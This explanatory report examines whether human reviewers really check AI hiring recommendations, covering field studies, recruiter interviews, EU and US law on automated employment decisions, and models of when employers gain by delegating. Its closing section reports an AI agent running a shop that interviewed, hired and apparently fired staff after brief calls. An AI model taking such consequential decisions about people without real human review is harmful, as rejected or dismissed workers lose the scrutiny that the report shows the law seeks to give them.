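The officers' decisions may have stayed steady because they weighed the score sensibly and noticed when it didn't fit the applicant, or because they hardly looked at it. Applicants with higher scores were admitted more often, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that the scores influenced the decisions. But the models had learned to predict admission from past decisions, so their scores would have matched the officers' choices fairly well even if nobody had read them. The experiment measures how much a different score changes the result, not whether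 the result is right. Officers who ignored the score would be unaffected by arbitrary differences in it, but would also miss any useful information it contained.

The university's arrangement made independent judgment easier than it is in most hiring. The university did not admit or reject anyone because of the score alone. The officers could read recommendation letters and reports from school counsellors, which the models had not used. They were also trained to consider the whole application, whereas recruiters often have only a few seconds for each résumé.

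Experts who can override an algorithm can act on their prejudices as well as their knowledge. Field studies that Lee and colleagues summarise show that these overrides can help or harm the people concerned. Staff who screen child welfare calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score. When they applied their own judgment, the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went forward was 9%, compared with 20% for the algorithm alone. In a related study, screeners were less likely to follow the score when it misestimated the risk, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. But in Kentucky, where a risk score determined the recommended bail conditions, judges overrode the recommendation in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

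### Choices made before there is anything to override

Control can also pass to an AI before it recommends anyone. Between September and December 2025, Surati and colleagues interviewed 22 American recruiting professionals who used generative AI in hiring. In many cases, an AI had written the job description, the interview questions and the rubric for scoring the answers, and had summarised the applications and interviews that the recruiters judged. Yet nearly all the recruiters felt that they alone made the decisions and that AI did the minor work.

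One recruitment director's team used an LLM to transcribe its conversations with hiring managers, pick out the main themes, and write the interview questions and rubrics. He said the team had little to add to the questions and rubrics, but insisted that it used no AI for "real decisions in hiring". Another recruiter attached AI summaries of interviews to the file for the hiring manager. The full transcripts were available, but hardly anyone opened them. A third used an AI agent that passed about 15% of applicants, and she moved those to the interview stage "almost blindly". She still felt in control because she was responsible and the agent followed her instructions.

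Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" in such cases. Suppose the hiring manager for the payroll job mentions that the last clerk had three years' experience as a payroll clerk. One LLM turns this remark into a requirement, and another summarises Ines's application but omits the size of the firm where she ran payroll under a different job title. The recruiter compares the summary with the requirement and rejects Ines. The recruiter really does make the decision, and would make the same one after an hour's thought. The record contains no override because she and the AI agree.

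A recruiter can't correct a mistake like this by overriding the AI, because both work from the same wrong requirement. In the notation above, *y* is close to zero for such errors, however conscientious the recruiter is. An employer can also let AI shape much of its hiring this way while truthfully telling applicants that a person decided on each of them.

Many of the recruiters had little say in whether to use AI. Some employers had made using it a company goal, and one recruiter had to find ways to use it more. Other recruiters turned to AI because applicants were already using it to send large numbers of polished but unsuitable applications. As résumés became less trustworthy, several recruiters relied more on instinct and on whether an applicant would fit the company's culture. They saw these judgments as the part of their work that AI could not do. Personal prejudice can easily influence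 such judgments, so recruiters may be keeping control of the ones they make least reliably.

Surati and colleagues also worry that recruiters, particularly junior ones, will lose the skills they need to supervise AI, since someone who has never written a rubric may not recognise a bad one. Some interviewees saw it differently, and used AI to learn about unfamiliar jobs or expected newcomers to develop other skills.

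The interviews are limited evidence of how common this is. The researchers approached 560 people on LinkedIn, and only 19 took part. They also relied on what recruiters told them, and did not examine whether AI-written requirements had changed who got the job. But the recruiters had little reason to exaggerate how much they left to AI, and several described leaving things to AI just after denying it.

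### What makes a human review real

A reviewer needs enough time to disagree. One who follows the table's best pattern, overriding 5% of right recommendations and 30% of wrong ones, would raise accuracy from 67% to 73.6%. If she only has time to examine one case in five and accepts the rest, she would raise it by about 1.3 points instead of 6.6, even with the same judgment.

An employer with little time for review can concentrate it on doubtful cases. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* describes a tool that does this for entries to an innovation competition. It estimates how likely each entry is to pass the first round and sorts the entries into "Pass", "Fail" and "To Review", and staff decide only on the last group. This may work better than letting people pick the doubtful cases, since participants in the Cologne research badly misjudged which images were difficult. In hiring, though, the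 AI would then be screening applicants, not just advising. The software can also be wrong about cases it rates as clear, as it would be if it didn't recognise Ines's job title. Reviewers would also need to read a random sample of the "Fail" group to find out how often this happens.

The reviewer also needs information that the AI did not produce. If she sees only a score and a summary, she can check whether they agree with each other but not whether either is right. At the least, she should read the application. A work sample, a reference or a conversation with the applicant is better, because it can reveal information that was unavailable to the AI. In the Philippines, for example, recruiters judged AI interviews alongside separate test results. A person should also check the job requirements and the rubric before applications arrive, since no later review will catch a mistake in them.

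Recruiters at Jobindex can get information independent of the AI by searching for candidates themselves. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies there and found that candidate lists were most gender-balanced when recruiters looked at the AI's suggestions and then ran their own searches. Lists from recruiters who skipped the suggestions were second, and lists from the AI alone were the least balanced. The recruiters decided for each job whether to consult the AI, often according to how difficult the job seemed, so the suggestions may not have caused the improvement. Gender balance also doesn't show whether the candidates were good. But these recruiters could add people the AI had missed, which someone who only approves or rejects recommendations can't do.

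A reviewer can avoid simply agreeing with the AI by writing down her own judgment before she sees its score. This makes disagreements visible, but the evaluators in Ghana show that it doesn't make people take good advice. An employer therefore needs a rule for disagreements, such as passing the application to a second reviewer who has seen neither the first reviewer's judgment nor the AI's score. The method takes longer because the reviewer has to read every application without the AI's help. Employers that don't have time to do this for all applications could do it for a random sample.

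Asking an AI for its reasons may help a reviewer find fault with its advice, but only if she reads them closely. Lane (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, tracked the mouse movements of people who screened entries to an innovation contest with advice from an AI. Those who engaged more deeply with the AI's recommendations to fail an entry on objective grounds overrode more of them, especially if the AI explained them in words, though the extra overrides were not necessarily right.

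An employer has to follow up on both applicants to find out whether overrides are right. When a recruiter and the AI prefer different applicants, the employer can send both to the next interview, with an interviewer who doesn't know who chose whom. If the recruiter's choice does better in more than half of these cases, her overrides are helping. An interview is only a rough guide to job performance, and a clear answer takes many disagreements. Even after 100, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. The employer should also compare the totals for men and women and for different ethnic groups, because a bias like the one in Wilson's experiment doesn't show in single cases.

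If a recruiter rarely overrides the AI, it may be excellent or she may have stopped reading the applications, and there will be few disagreements to follow up. An employer can find out which by adding pairs of invented applications, with one clearly stronger than the other, and attaching a recommendation for the weaker one. Her mistakes on these pairs don't harm real applicants. The share of these recommendations that she overrides directly estimates *y*, and similar pairs with a correct recommendation give an estimate of *x*.

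The recruiter should then see her own results. Yanagizawa-Drott points out that athletes get constant feedback from their coaches, while people in most professions get very little. A recruiter who learns that only 39 of her last 100 overrides were right has good reason to override less, but if 75 were right, she can trust herself more.

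## What the law says about automated employment decisions

An employer's use of an AI system can be legal or illegal depending on whether a person really reviews its output. An employer needs a special justification to let software reject applicants by itself in the European Union (EU), but not in most of the United States, as long as the employer doesn't discriminate.

Some laws give applicants rights they can invoke, such as having a person reconsider a rejection. Others require employers to have someone oversee the system, or to audit it and tell applicants about it. Under discrimination law, the employer, and perhaps the software's vendor, is liable for discriminatory results, mostly regardless of the procedure used.

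### Europe's right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, describes the article as a general ban with exceptions. An employer may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if a specific law allows it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. If the employer relies on necessity or consent, the applicant can still express her view, contest the decision and demand that a person step in.

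Applicants can rarely consent freely, because they may not get the job if they refuse. Necessity is the more useful exception for employers. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's privacy regulators accept that a popular employer with tens of thousands of applications for one position may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones. The exception might cover the micro1 advertisement, which drew 34,493 applications, but almost certainly not a payroll job that drew 200.

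Under the same guidelines, an employer can't avoid the ban by having a recruiter sign every rejection as a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. An appeal court in Amsterdam took a similar view of dismissals in 2023. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud and said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the staff's part in the decisions was little more than symbolic.

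In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU went further, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had turned a woman down after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, she got only a general outline. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions because it only supplied scores to lenders. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman could not have got an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would not have made the decision and the lender would not have known how the score was calculated.

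In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the Court looked for real authority rather than formal authority. The same reasoning applies to a vendor that scores job applicants. If a recruiter rejects nearly everyone who scores below 60, the score may count as the decision even though she signs every rejection. Article 22 would then cover an AI that officially only advises. The Court did not specify how heavily someone has to rely on a score. A poor SCHUFA score led to a refusal in almost every case, so a recruiter who often overrides the software is probably outside the ban, but one who follows it 90% of the time may be covered.

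The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision. In a 2025 case about an Austrian credit check, the Court held that the company has to explain which personal data it used and how, and that a complex formula is not enough. The company can do this by saying how much different data would have changed the result. For Ines, the explanation might be that a job title the software recognised would have added ten points to her score.

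In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen Article 22 in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would no longer treat automated decisions as prohibited in principle. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise among the member states had dropped the change. Article 22 will keep its present wording unless later negotiations revive the change.

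### Review on request in Colorado and California

Colorado will soon give rejected applicants a similar right. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024, then postponed it from February to June 2026 while it faced industry criticism and a challenge in federal court, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. In May 2026, before the law took effect, the governor signed a replacement that removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

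Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires employers to tell applicants in advance that they use automated technology in their decisions. An employer that rejects an applicant has 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language. Applicants can then correct errors in their personal data and ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer needs training, the authority to override the decision and enough information to understand the main factors behind the system's output. The reviewer must also consider the original evidence and not simply default to that output.

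These rights apply whenever a score or ranking is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Ines could therefore ask for a review in Colorado even if a recruiter made the decision on an AI's advice. But under Article 22, she would first have to show that the recruiter's role was nominal or that the score had effectively determined the decision.

The law also has large gaps. Employers have to offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and an employer that gets 150 requests for a single vacancy may argue that reviewing them all would cost too much. Applicants can correct facts about themselves but not the score. Tools that only summarise or organise information for a human reader are exempt, so the law would probably not apply if a recruiter rejected Ines because an LLM's summary left something out. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* explains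 that applicants can't sue under the law because only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

California privacy regulations that bind larger businesses from January 1, 2027 give people a right to opt out of automated decisions. An employer can instead offer an appeal to a person with the power to overturn the decision. The regulations cover only technology that decides without meaningful human involvement. They also exempt hiring software used solely to assess whether applicants can do the job, provided it works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An employer could easily claim that its software meets these conditions, and an applicant would find that hard to disprove.

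### Oversight duties that start in 2027

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their risk. Most AI that filters job applications, evaluates candidates, or informs decisions about promotion and dismissal is high-risk under Annex III. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias and override their output. Under Article 26, employers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must tell applicants that the system is in use.

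The AI Act does not require an employer to have a person decide on each applicant. An employer could satisfy the Act's oversight rules by having one trained employee supervise software that rejects thousands of people. The limit on AI deciding alone comes from the GDPR.

The duties were meant to apply from August 2026. Euronews (2025) reported in November 2025 that the Commission wanted to postpone them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved the date for Annex III systems to December 2, 2027, mainly because the technical standards were late. Systems on the market or in use before that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer that installs screening software in November 2027 and makes no significant design changes could therefore avoid the duties indefinitely.

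Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems. Applicants probably can't rely on it yet, because the rules that define which systems are high-risk have been postponed, although Article 86 itself has not. Since February 2025, the Act has banned employers from using AI to infer people's emotions at work, and the Commission's guidelines extend this ban to job interviews.

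The strictest European rule concerns dismissal. Under a 2024 directive on platform work, such as driving or delivering for an app, a human being must make any decision to suspend or end someone's contract or account. This applies even if the worker consents to an automated decision or the platform has a very large number of cases. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to put the rule into national law.

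### Audits that set no standard

New York City's Local Law 144 relies on publicity. Employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test them for bias every year, publish a summary, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using them. For each sex and ethnic group, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group.

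If the software passes 30 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the employer can publish the 0.75 and keep using the software. The audit doesn't cover age or disability. It also doesn't measure how often the software wrongly rejects applicants, so software that picked applicants at random would get ratios close to 1.

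The city's rules apply only if the software's output replaces human judgment, counts for more than any other criterion or overrules a person's conclusion. An employer can decide for itself whether its recruiters give the output that much weight. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues report that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the remaining employers were breaking the law, since some may not have used such software and others may have decided that the law didn't cover them.

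Enforcement has been weak too. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that the New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city had sent complaints to the wrong place and reviewed published audits superficially. City officials had looked at 32 companies and found one violation, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so an employer could owe a substantial amount if the city pursued it.

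### Liability, whoever made the decision

American law prohibits discrimination against job applicants on grounds such as race, sex, disability and, for people 40 or older, age. Applicants can win a case by showing either that the employer intentionally treated them worse on one of these grounds, or that a neutral-looking procedure disproportionately excluded their group and was not justified by the needs of the job. Lawyers call the second kind of discrimination disparate impact.

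The best-known settlement over automatic rejection involved deliberate discrimination. According to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), iTutorGroup, which hired online tutors, had set its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. It turned away more than 200 qualified Americans. One applicant discovered this when she reapplied with a later date of birth and got an interview. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023, and no court ruled on the claim.

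An explicit age limit is easy to prove once someone finds it. But a model trained on past hires may disadvantage older people without one, so applicants usually have to argue disparate impact. Federal agencies have largely stopped helping them. Mills notes that an April 2025 executive order told agencies to give disparate impact low priority, but applicants can still sue on their own.

Some states have since strengthened their laws. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 bans uses of AI in employment decisions that have a discriminatory effect. In Connecticut, employers have been unable since October 2026 to defend themselves against a discrimination claim by pointing out that software made the decision. California's civil rights regulations have explicitly covered automated systems since October 2025, and they treat an employer's efforts to test for bias as relevant evidence.

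The law is less clear on when an applicant can hold the vendor liable, and the main case testing this is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, says that employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2024 the federal court in San Francisco let his disparate impact claim proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Labor and Employment Law Insights' *California Court Finds That HR Vendors Using Artificial Intelligence Can Be Liable* (2024) explains that the court rejected the separate theory that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed the intentional discrimination claim. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* quotes the court's warning that distinguishing software from human decision-makers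 could "gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

The latest ruling on the claims themselves, issued on June 22, 2026, also let claims under California's discrimination law proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that this law makes an agent directly liable for its actions on an employer's behalf, so Workday could be liable even if its customers are not. The law may also protect applicants outside California, because Workday allegedly runs its screening tools from the state. The court has not decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone.

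More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the group, and the hearing is on March 9, 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", because recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of these people. Applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not.

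Workday's first argument relies on formal authority. Whether it succeeds may depend on how recruiters actually used the scores. That use could vary between employers, which would make a group claim harder. The applicants also lack some of the best evidence. According to CDF Labor Law (2026), the court let Workday keep its internal bias tests confidential because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice.

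An employer and a vendor can also agree by contract which of them pays if the software discriminates. From January, Colorado will void clauses in such agreements that protect a party from the cost of its own discriminatory use of the technology (Holland & Knight, 2026).

### One rejection in three places

If the software misreads Ines's job title, scores her one point below the pass mark and rejects her without human involvement, what she can legally demand depends on where she applied.

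| What Ines wants | Germany | New York City | US state without a specific law |
|---|---|---|---|
| To know that software was involved | Yes | Yes, in advance | No |
| The reasons for her score | Yes | No | No |
| A person to reconsider her | Yes, if the employer relies on necessity or consent | She can ask, but the employer can refuse | No |
| The results of a bias audit | No | Yes, a summary | No |
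| Compensation for discrimination | Yes, if she has a case | Yes, if she has a case | Yes, if she has a case |

In Germany, Ines can ask the employer for her data and an explanation, then contest the rejection and point out what her job title means. If no valid exception applies, the employer should not have rejected her by automated decision. She can complain to the data protection authority for free and claim damages for any harm, but she can't demand the job. If she suspects discrimination, she normally has only two months after the rejection to make a claim under German equality law. In larger German firms, the works council, which employees elect, must approve selection guidelines, including any drawn up with AI. Employees may therefore have had a say in the guidelines before Ines applied.

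In New York City, the employer must include instructions for requesting an alternative procedure in its notice to the applicant, but Wang and colleagues point out that the employer doesn't have to provide one. She can find out what kinds of data the software collects and whether it selects women less often than men, but she wouldn't learn about the job title from either.

In a state without a specific law on automated employment decisions, an applicant rejected because software misread her job title can file a discrimination complaint with the EEOC, usually within 180 or 300 days. But misreading a job title isn't illegal in itself. She would have to link the mistake to a characteristic the law protects, for instance by showing that the software regularly misreads job titles from abroad and so excludes people of a particular national origin. She would also need to know that software had rejected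 her, and the employer doesn't have to tell her.

*Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, a pending case filed in California in January 2026, concerns a vendor that allegedly profiles and scores applicants without telling them enough. If the courts treat such profiles as consumer reports, like credit files, federal law would entitle applicants in every state to see them and dispute errors.

### Does it help to require a human?

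Requiring a human can be justified even if people choose no better than software. Rejected applicants need someone with the power to correct a mistake, and employers may not provide one voluntarily, because wrongful rejections do them little harm. Having to pay people to review decisions also gives employers a reason not to reject applicants thoughtlessly by the thousand.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that they don't work. People are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, since they follow bad recommendations and override good ones. The policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable without correcting them, and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to whoever is overseeing the system.

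Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, and to show by experiment that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to approve the plan through a democratic process.

Some laws address reviewers' tendency to defer to software. Colorado's definition of meaningful review excludes a recruiter who only signs off, and the AI Act requires developers to take automation bias into account. But forbidding a reviewer to default to the software doesn't make her notice its mistakes. Green's demand for evidence applies to these rules too, and neither requires employers to show how many errors their reviewers catch.

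*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists several reasons for involving a person besides correcting errors, including respect for the people affected and having someone accountable. Green's evidence on accuracy doesn't refute these reasons, but they support only rules that give the reviewer the power to change the decision.

Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), distinguishes human oversight that is required to make a decision from oversight that corrects a decision already made. Green's objection seems strongest against requiring a person to approve every output, because that person sees hundreds of cases with no sign of which are wrong. It is weaker against review on request, where someone who knows the case has already picked it out and can explain what the software misunderstood, as Ines could about her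 job title. Most of the evidence that people check AI poorly comes from reviewers who had no such help. Review on request still doesn't help people who don't know that software rejected them, or who don't think complaining is worth the effort.

Green's proposal would need adapting for private employers, because they don't hold votes on their hiring software. A regulator could require employers to test their reviewers with invented applications and report the results. Large employers could do this fairly cheaply, but a firm that hires three people a year could not and might need to rely on its vendor's tests.

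## When it pays an employer to hand over the decision

An employer that may legally let an AI system decide alone still has to work out whether it would gain by doing so. Compared with leaving the choice to a manager, the gain from one vacancy is

(*a* − *h*) × *V* + *s* − *A* − *R*.

The AI picks the better of two applicants with probability *a*, and the manager does so with probability *h*. The better applicant is worth *V* more to the employer than the other. Handing over the decision also saves *s* in screening costs, but it costs the employer *A* in good applicants lost because they don't want software to judge them, and an expected *R* in lawsuits and bad publicity.

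In the hiring experiment by Dargnies and colleagues, *a* was 0.67 and *h* was 0.56. Suppose, with invented figures for the rest, that *V* is $10,000, *s* is $300, *A* is $400 and *R* is $500. The employer then gains $1,100 from better choices and $300 from cheaper screening but loses $900, for a net gain of $500. The table shows how far each input can change, with the others fixed, before the gain disappears.

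| Input | In the example | Handing over stops paying if it is |
|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy, *a* | 67% | below 62% |
| Manager's accuracy, *h* | 56% | above 61% |
| Value of the better applicant, *V* | $10,000 | below about $5,450 |
| Screening cost saved, *s* | $300 | (still $200 ahead at zero) |
| Cost of lost applicants, *A* | $400 | above $900 |
| Legal and reputational cost, *R* | $500 | above $1,000 |

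A difference of five points in either accuracy reverses the result, and hardly any employer can measure accuracy that precisely. Even an employer that knew how both applicants in every pair would have performed would need about 340 pairs to estimate the software's accuracy to within five points. A firm that hires 20 people a year has to rely on the vendor's tests, which may have been done for other jobs.

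A more valuable job doesn't necessarily strengthen the case for AI. If *V* is $50,000 and the AI keeps its 11-point lead, its better choices are worth $5,500. But if the AI is three points worse than the manager at choosing a finance director, the employer loses $1,500 on the choice alone.

The average legal cost per vacancy, *R*, also understates the risk. An *R* of $500 could be a 1% chance of a $50,000 claim. If an employer fills 1,000 vacancies with the same software, a fault in the software affects all of them at once, so the employer faces something closer to a 1% chance of losing $50 million than 1,000 separate small risks. A cautious employer will give that risk more weight than the average of $500 per vacancy.

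The employer can also have a manager decide with the AI's advice. In the earlier example with these accuracies, a manager who overrode the AI at random picked the better applicant 63.6% of the time, and one who overrode it mostly when it was wrong picked the better applicant 73.6% of the time. If advice saves no screening costs but avoids *A* and *R* completely, it is worth $760 with the first manager and $1,760 with the second, compared with $500 for letting the AI decide alone. If half of *A* and *R* remain, advice is worth $310 and $1,310, so keeping the manager is still better than letting the AI decide alone only if the manager uses the advice well.

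### The manager's own interest

The manager's calculation is different. Suppose she gets 5% of the value of a better choice, perhaps through a bonus or through having fewer payroll errors to sort out. Her share of the $1,100 is $55. If making the choice herself is worth $100 to her, she gains $45 by refusing to hand it over, while her employer loses $500. The $100 is invented, but many people in the lottery experiments did pay to keep a choice.

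Some reluctance therefore comes from a conflict of interest inside the firm, and better information about the software won't remove it. The employer could pay the manager $50 per vacancy to delegate, which would leave both better off, or raise her share of the gain above 9%. But it is hard to know when to offer this, because she will say that she notices things about applicants that the software misses, and the employer usually can't check whether she is right.

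The same conflict can make a recruiter too willing to delegate. Suppose the AI is right only half the time, so that handing over the decision costs the employer $600 in worse choices and $1,200 overall. A recruiter who bears 5% of the $600 and values making the decision herself at $100 loses $130 by delegating. If she would pay $150 to be rid of the applications, she will hand them over.

### Why the better predictor should not always decide

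An employer who places no value on control for its own sake may still have a good reason to leave the decision with a manager. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) adapted Aghion and Tirole's model in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* to show that giving an AI authority can make people put less effort into gathering information.

In a hiring version of their model, an AI takes the boss's place and identifies the best applicant for the owner with probability *E*, without effort. The manager is the subordinate, informed with a probability *e* that rises with her effort, and her favourite is worth a fraction α of the best applicant to the owner. Whoever has authority decides if informed, and otherwise accepts the other's recommendation. As a share of what the best applicant is worth, the owner gets

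*E* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α if the AI has authority, and

*e* × α + (1 − *e*) × *E* if the manager has it.

The manager works less hard when the AI has authority, because her effort then matters only in the cases where the AI has no answer. If she worked equally hard either way, the owner could never lose by giving the AI authority, because the AI picks the owner's favourite. If the burden of effort rises with its square, the manager is informed with probability *b* × (1 − *E*) when the AI has authority and *b* × (1 − β*E*) when she has it. Here *b* is how much she cares about getting her favourite, and β is the fraction of that satisfaction she gets from the AI's choice.

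Take *E* = 0.7, α = 0.9, β = 0.5 and *b* = 0.8, all invented.

| Arrangement | How often the manager is informed | What the owner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Manager alone, no AI | 80% | 72.0% |
| AI has authority | 24% | 76.5% |
| Manager has authority, AI fills in | 52% | 80.4% |

The AI is informed more often than the manager in both arrangements that include it, yet the owner does best by letting the manager decide. This changes if the manager's tastes differ more from the owner's, for instance because she prefers people from her old firm. Once the owner values her favourite at less than about 81% of the best applicant's value, the AI should have authority.

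Giving authority to a mediocre AI can leave the owner worse off than having no AI. If the AI is informed only 30% of the time, the owner gets 65%, compared with 72% from the manager alone, because the manager cuts her effort by more than the AI can make up for. With these figures, an AI in charge has to be informed more than 61% of the time for the owner to do better than without it.

Athey and colleagues conclude from this that an owner might deliberately install an "unreliable" AI, less accurate than the technology allows, to keep people alert. Or the owner might leave the manager in charge and choose an "antagonistic" AI, whose recommendations the manager dislikes so much that she does the work to avoid relying on them. Miller (2020) describes Athey's hiring example, in which managers favour people who look like them. An unbiased AI that only advises could spur such managers to read every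 application so that they can argue for their favourites. Letting the AI overrule them would remove the bias but leave them with little reason to make an effort.

The model includes only the owner's gains. A hiring tool made deliberately worse would wrongly reject applicants, and a deliberately biased one could well be illegal. The model also assumes that the manager could become well informed if she tried. That is realistic for the last five candidates for a payroll job but not for 34,493 applications, so the model supports human authority mainly at the end of the process. Dell'Acqua's finding that recruiters were less accurate with a better AI suggests that the loss of effort is real, but nobody has measured it in a company that moved authority from managers to software.

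### More applications, less information

Rising screening costs make it harder for employers to stay reluctant. *AI sludge has entered the job search* (The Star, 2025) reports that applications on LinkedIn rose by more than 45% in a year, to an average of 11,000 a minute. ChatGPT can work every keyword from a job description into a résumé, and some people pay for AI agents that find vacancies and apply on their behalf. Daniel Chait, the head of the hiring software firm Greenhouse, calls this an "AI doom loop" (Fortune, 2025).

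If the payroll job drew 45% more applications, the recruiter would have 290 to read instead of 200. At five minutes each, reading them would take about 24 hours instead of 17, but choosing among the last five candidates would take as long as before. The increase in applications is therefore a much stronger reason to let AI screen applicants than to let it decide alone.

The applications have also become less informative. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with and without ChatGPT, and evaluators judged their expertise, which the researchers already knew. With ChatGPT, the pitches were better but more alike, and the evaluators' errors rose by 4% to 9%. The evaluators also wanted about 6% to 9% more of other, costlier evidence, such as background checks.

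The researchers' model treats the quality of a pitch as a sum:

quality = effort + expertise + help from AI + noise.

An evaluator sees only the overall quality of the pitch. If AI helps weak candidates about as much as strong ones, or slightly more, that quality becomes a worse guide to expertise. The average squared error in estimating expertise is (1 − ρ²) times the variance of expertise, where ρ is the correlation between expertise and the quality of the pitch. If ρ falls from 0.50 to 0.45, for example, the error rises by about 6%. But if AI helps experts much more than others, pitches become more informative. The researchers found this among people from non-English-speaking countries, perhaps because poor English had hidden what the experts knew.

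Less informative applications lower both *a* and *h*, because the same letters mislead both people and AI, so they don't by themselves favour software. They give an advantage to whoever can collect new information cheaply, which strengthens the case for AI interviews more than the case for letting AI decide.

Recruiters also feel pressure from competitors that use AI. Yet those who spoke to Surati and colleagues reported only marginal gains in efficiency and no transformation in how well the people they placed fitted their jobs. Some companies claim much larger gains. eWeek's *Job Seekers* repeats a claim by the chief executive of the restaurant chain Chipotle that an AI hiring platform cut hiring time by 75%. That figure doesn't show whether the new staff are any good, though filling shifts sooner may matter more to a restaurant that is short of people.

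### What employers were doing in late 2026

In November 2026, Greenhouse published a poll of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in the US, Britain, Ireland, Germany and Australia. According to Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026), 52% of employers had already introduced structured AI interviews, and 73% either had them or planned to introduce them within a year. Of those that had introduced them, 40% said they had found strong candidates they would otherwise have missed.

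Greenhouse sells hiring software, and the people who answer its polls may use such software more than most. Hale (2026), in *Over half of firms are still holding off using AI for recruitment*, reported less enthusiasm in September. The previous December, SHRM put the share of US organisations using AI in recruiting at 27%, also well below Greenhouse's figure.

Employers' plans are a poor guide to what they will do. eWeek reports that in a 2024 survey by Resume Builder, a firm that sells résumé tools, seven in ten companies planned to use AI in hiring by 2025. The samples differ too much to measure how far SHRM's 27% falls short of those plans, but the comparison is a reason to discount the 73%.

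Employers have responded to the flood of applications with more human contact as well as more software. In Greenhouse's poll, 57% of recruiters had added another human interview. Ninety percent of employers believed they had turned away real candidates because they suspected a fake or AI-generated application, and 34% said they often did so. These wrongful rejections by people lower *h*.

None of these figures shows how often AI decides alone. Even Greenhouse, which would profit from more automation, tells its customers to have a recruiter review the AI's scores before advancing or rejecting anyone. Chait says people should stay accountable for every hiring decision. Vendors have their own reasons to give this advice, since the Workday case could make them liable. But the advice also suggests that Greenhouse doesn't expect many customers to want software that makes the final choice.

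### A shop where an AI did the hiring

AI agents have hired people in a few documented cases. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, took a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco. An agent called Luna got a budget of $100,000, a company payment card and a connection to the internet, with instructions to set up a profitable shop there. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports that Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, advertised on Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes. Luna turned down computer science students because they lacked retail experience.

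In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) counts two full-time workers hired this way. Pirate Wires counts three, including a part-timer who called it "the easiest job I've ever had". Lichtenberg also reports that an agent at Andon Labs' café in Sweden advertised for a barista, screened the résumés, interviewed by phone and made the offer.

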